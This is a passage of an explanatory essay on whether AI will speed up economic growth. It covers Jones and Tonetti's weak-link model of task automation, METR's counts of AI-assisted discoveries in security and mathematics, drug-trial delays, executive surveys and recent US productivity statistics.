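Tasks are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the constant-elasticity function, which described research effort earlier, to the whole economy. If AI could do some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

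where s is the share of output that pays for those tasks today and σ is again the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose the free tasks account for 5% of output and σ is 0.5. The exponent is then one, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5.3%, if the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed. If the people and machines that used to do the free tasks moved to the remaining ones, the gain would be about 10.8%.

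| Tasks that become free | Share of output | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| The example above | 5% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 17% |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The last row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all work a person could do remotely on a computer. They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But nobody has observed an economy with free cognitive work, so the right value is uncertain. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

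### How long the delay might be

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines gradually take over more tasks, both in production and in research. To estimate the pace of automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks much faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, the economy's productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

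Jones and Tonetti then simulate one future in which AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Business as a whole | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
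| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both cases because automation helps to produce ideas, which lead to more automation. In the slow case, growth is heading for 19% a year but takes a very long time to get there. Jones and Tonetti find that weak links could delay an explosion in growth by decades, and that it would never happen if there were a few tasks machines could never do. If people always had to do 3% of the tasks, growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

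We can't use current growth to predict which of these outcomes will occur. In the slow case, for about 75 years, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same as one that never will.

The numbers are fragile because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated, an approach Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary, and an earlier version put the gain in 2060 at 19%.

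### Could the remaining tasks go quickly?

The main reply is that the share of automated tasks may rise much faster than it has in the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

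Jones and Tonetti's model shows what this would take. When capital's share of income is stable, and leaving out minor sources of productivity, annual growth is roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × (yearly percentage fall in people's share of tasks)

Since 1950, people's share has fallen by about 1.7% a year, halving about every 40 years. For the economy to grow 30% a year, the share would have to fall by about 20% a year, halving about every three and a half years.

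That would be a complete break with the past, but so would AI that could do most cognitive work. Davidson and colleagues' result that fast enough automation preserves explosive growth also supports the reply. But for the reply to hold, AI would soon have to take over physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Even if robots could do such work, people might not accept them.

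Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones about the medium term. Both sides of the debate accept that AI will keep improving rapidly, but they disagree about how soon it will automate the last tasks.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also accelerate without AI getting much better at the work the rest of the economy needs, because the core loop depends only on narrow capabilities, while output depends on broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for broad capabilities to accelerate. The strengths of the feedback loops, plus a term for how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes over time, must still add up to more than one. If that effect shrinks, the term is negative and the condition is harder to meet.

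Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes the next gain 0.3% less useful for broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, the laboratory would see efficiency's growth rate rise by 7%, while its customers would see the growth rate of broad capabilities fall by 13%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the rest of the economy could speed up less than AI if there is too little data to train broad capabilities. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might let AI surpass people at improving algorithms but not at practical work. Naam similarly expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check the answers, but not necessarily elsewhere.

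The two kinds of capability overlap. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Skills learned on checkable tasks could eventually spread to other work.

### Are discoveries outside AI speeding up?

If AI first helps fields where results can be checked, discoveries should already be coming faster there. For METR's *Q* (August 2026), AI agents collected records of public discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and METR looked for changes in the pace, especially around January 2026. METR counted all discoveries, whether or not AI had helped, and warns that the data probably still contain mistakes.

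Computer security showed the sharpest rise. The table compares reported vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might exploit) in four sets of software. OpenSSL is a library for encrypting data, and cURL is a tool for transferring it.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 46% |
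| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1% |

AI's true share may be higher, because people don't always say how they found a flaw. But part of the rise could come from more spending on looking for flaws. For example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

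Finding more vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. In the first half of 2026, reported vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. This gap may narrow, because attacks can come months or years after a vulnerability is reported. Jones warns that weak links could make AI's risks arrive before its benefits, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

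METR found that mathematics had probably sped up, but the acceleration was hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. A better indicator is how quickly mathematicians solve problems from lists made before AI could help. By August, AI had contributed to solving three of these problems in 2026, including by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale had put on his list of problems for the 21st century. METR considered this weak evidence because such lists are short and solutions are rare.

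The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. In August, METR still counted as open six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems published in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each. OpenAI has since published an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. These are enormous advances, but in a field where a computer can check each step of a proof and nobody has to build anything.

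Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because METR found no clear acceleration across seven measures of algorithmic progress, most of which are very easy to check. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and the only change credited to AI made it 0.6% faster. The commercial solver Gurobi, which businesses use for problems such as scheduling, became 13% faster in its 2024 release but only 0.6% faster in 2025. AI did set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

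METR finds this puzzling, since AI has done well on individual optimisation problems. People may have spent less on AI for these problems than on AI for security, or the problems may be harder for AI. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, which would hide the progress that matters most for the core loop. METR's later measurements at Anthropic make secrecy plausible, because they suggest faster progress than the public records show.

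Weak links can also limit speedups within AI development. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system that searches for better algorithms, made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

In mid-2026, science as a whole still showed only faint signs of acceleration. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined a large collection of research papers and found that output grew fastest in AI, with many more papers about language models. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. These measures could miss a few very important discoveries, and the study predates the autumn's proofs.

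### A drug still has to pass its trials

Drug development shows how slow the remaining steps can be. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with the help of AI. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, it will rise 27- to 81-fold in that time.

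Much of the time it takes to develop a drug doesn't depend on intelligence. To test a drug for lung disease, doctors have to recruit patients, treat them, and wait to see whether their lungs get worse. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight years to test. If AI made the first stage instant, the drug would arrive in eight years instead of twelve, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

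AI can increase the number of new drugs without shortening trials. If twice as many of the candidates entering trials worked, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs. AI might also help doctors design smaller trials or find suitable patients sooner. These improvements could be very valuable, but they would take years to increase approvals and even longer to improve people's health.

### What companies report

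Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Using AI this little limits how much it can raise output. If AI doubled what someone achieved in 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Executives may misjudge how much their employees use AI.

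Yotzov and colleagues also found that, on average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast amounts to about half a percentage point a year, which would be significant for a national economy but far below explosive growth.

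A smaller survey, of 734 executives, helps explain why gains are hard to see. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that most firms' use of AI was shallow, often little more than paying for subscriptions. They also found a productivity paradox, which they attribute mainly to a delay before improvements bring in revenue. For example, an AI-designed product doesn't raise a firm's measured productivity until customers buy it.

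### AI in the national statistics

American productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

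The third-quarter productivity figure may well rise, because three weeks after its release the government revised economic growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot, so the average over several years is a better guide.

AI probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. The recent improvement likely reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They completed most of their analysis in June, so they could not account for the strong third quarter. They expect AI's effects to become large eventually.

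Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity growth differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put it at 0.7 points. The second figure equals the rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, but the match doesn't confirm the forecast, because the rise began before ChatGPT existed and the forecasts use a different measure of productivity, which also takes account of machines.

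The data are evidence against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation as a description of the present. It starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030, while the actual economy is on course to grow 2.6% in 2026. Wall Street firms expect growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). The simulation could still be right about what happens once a faster period of automation begins.

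Spending on AI can raise GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive, because a new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). The same kind of spending adds little to Canadian GDP because about 75% of the equipment is imported, according to Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*.

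### What the statistics miss

New technologies often take years to raise productivity because businesses first use them to do the same work in the same way. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that the larger gains come when businesses rethink what they do. For example, Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its books, while Amazon used it to reinvent bookselling.

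Reorganising can lower measured productivity at first. If a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, it may sell 5% less this year, and the statistics don't count the new design as output. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with either large or small gains later, so an economist who argues that large gains are merely delayed needs other evidence, such as firms that have finished reorganising and now produce much more.

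National statistics also miss much of what consumers gain from AI. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 to them, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80. If they use a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200, GDP may fall even though they are better off.

These benefits could be substantial and still be small relative to GDP. If 100 million Americans each gained $50 a month in benefits that GDP doesn't count, the total would be $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP. For the economy to grow 30% a year without GDP showing it, uncounted benefits would have to increase by roughly $9 trillion in a single year.
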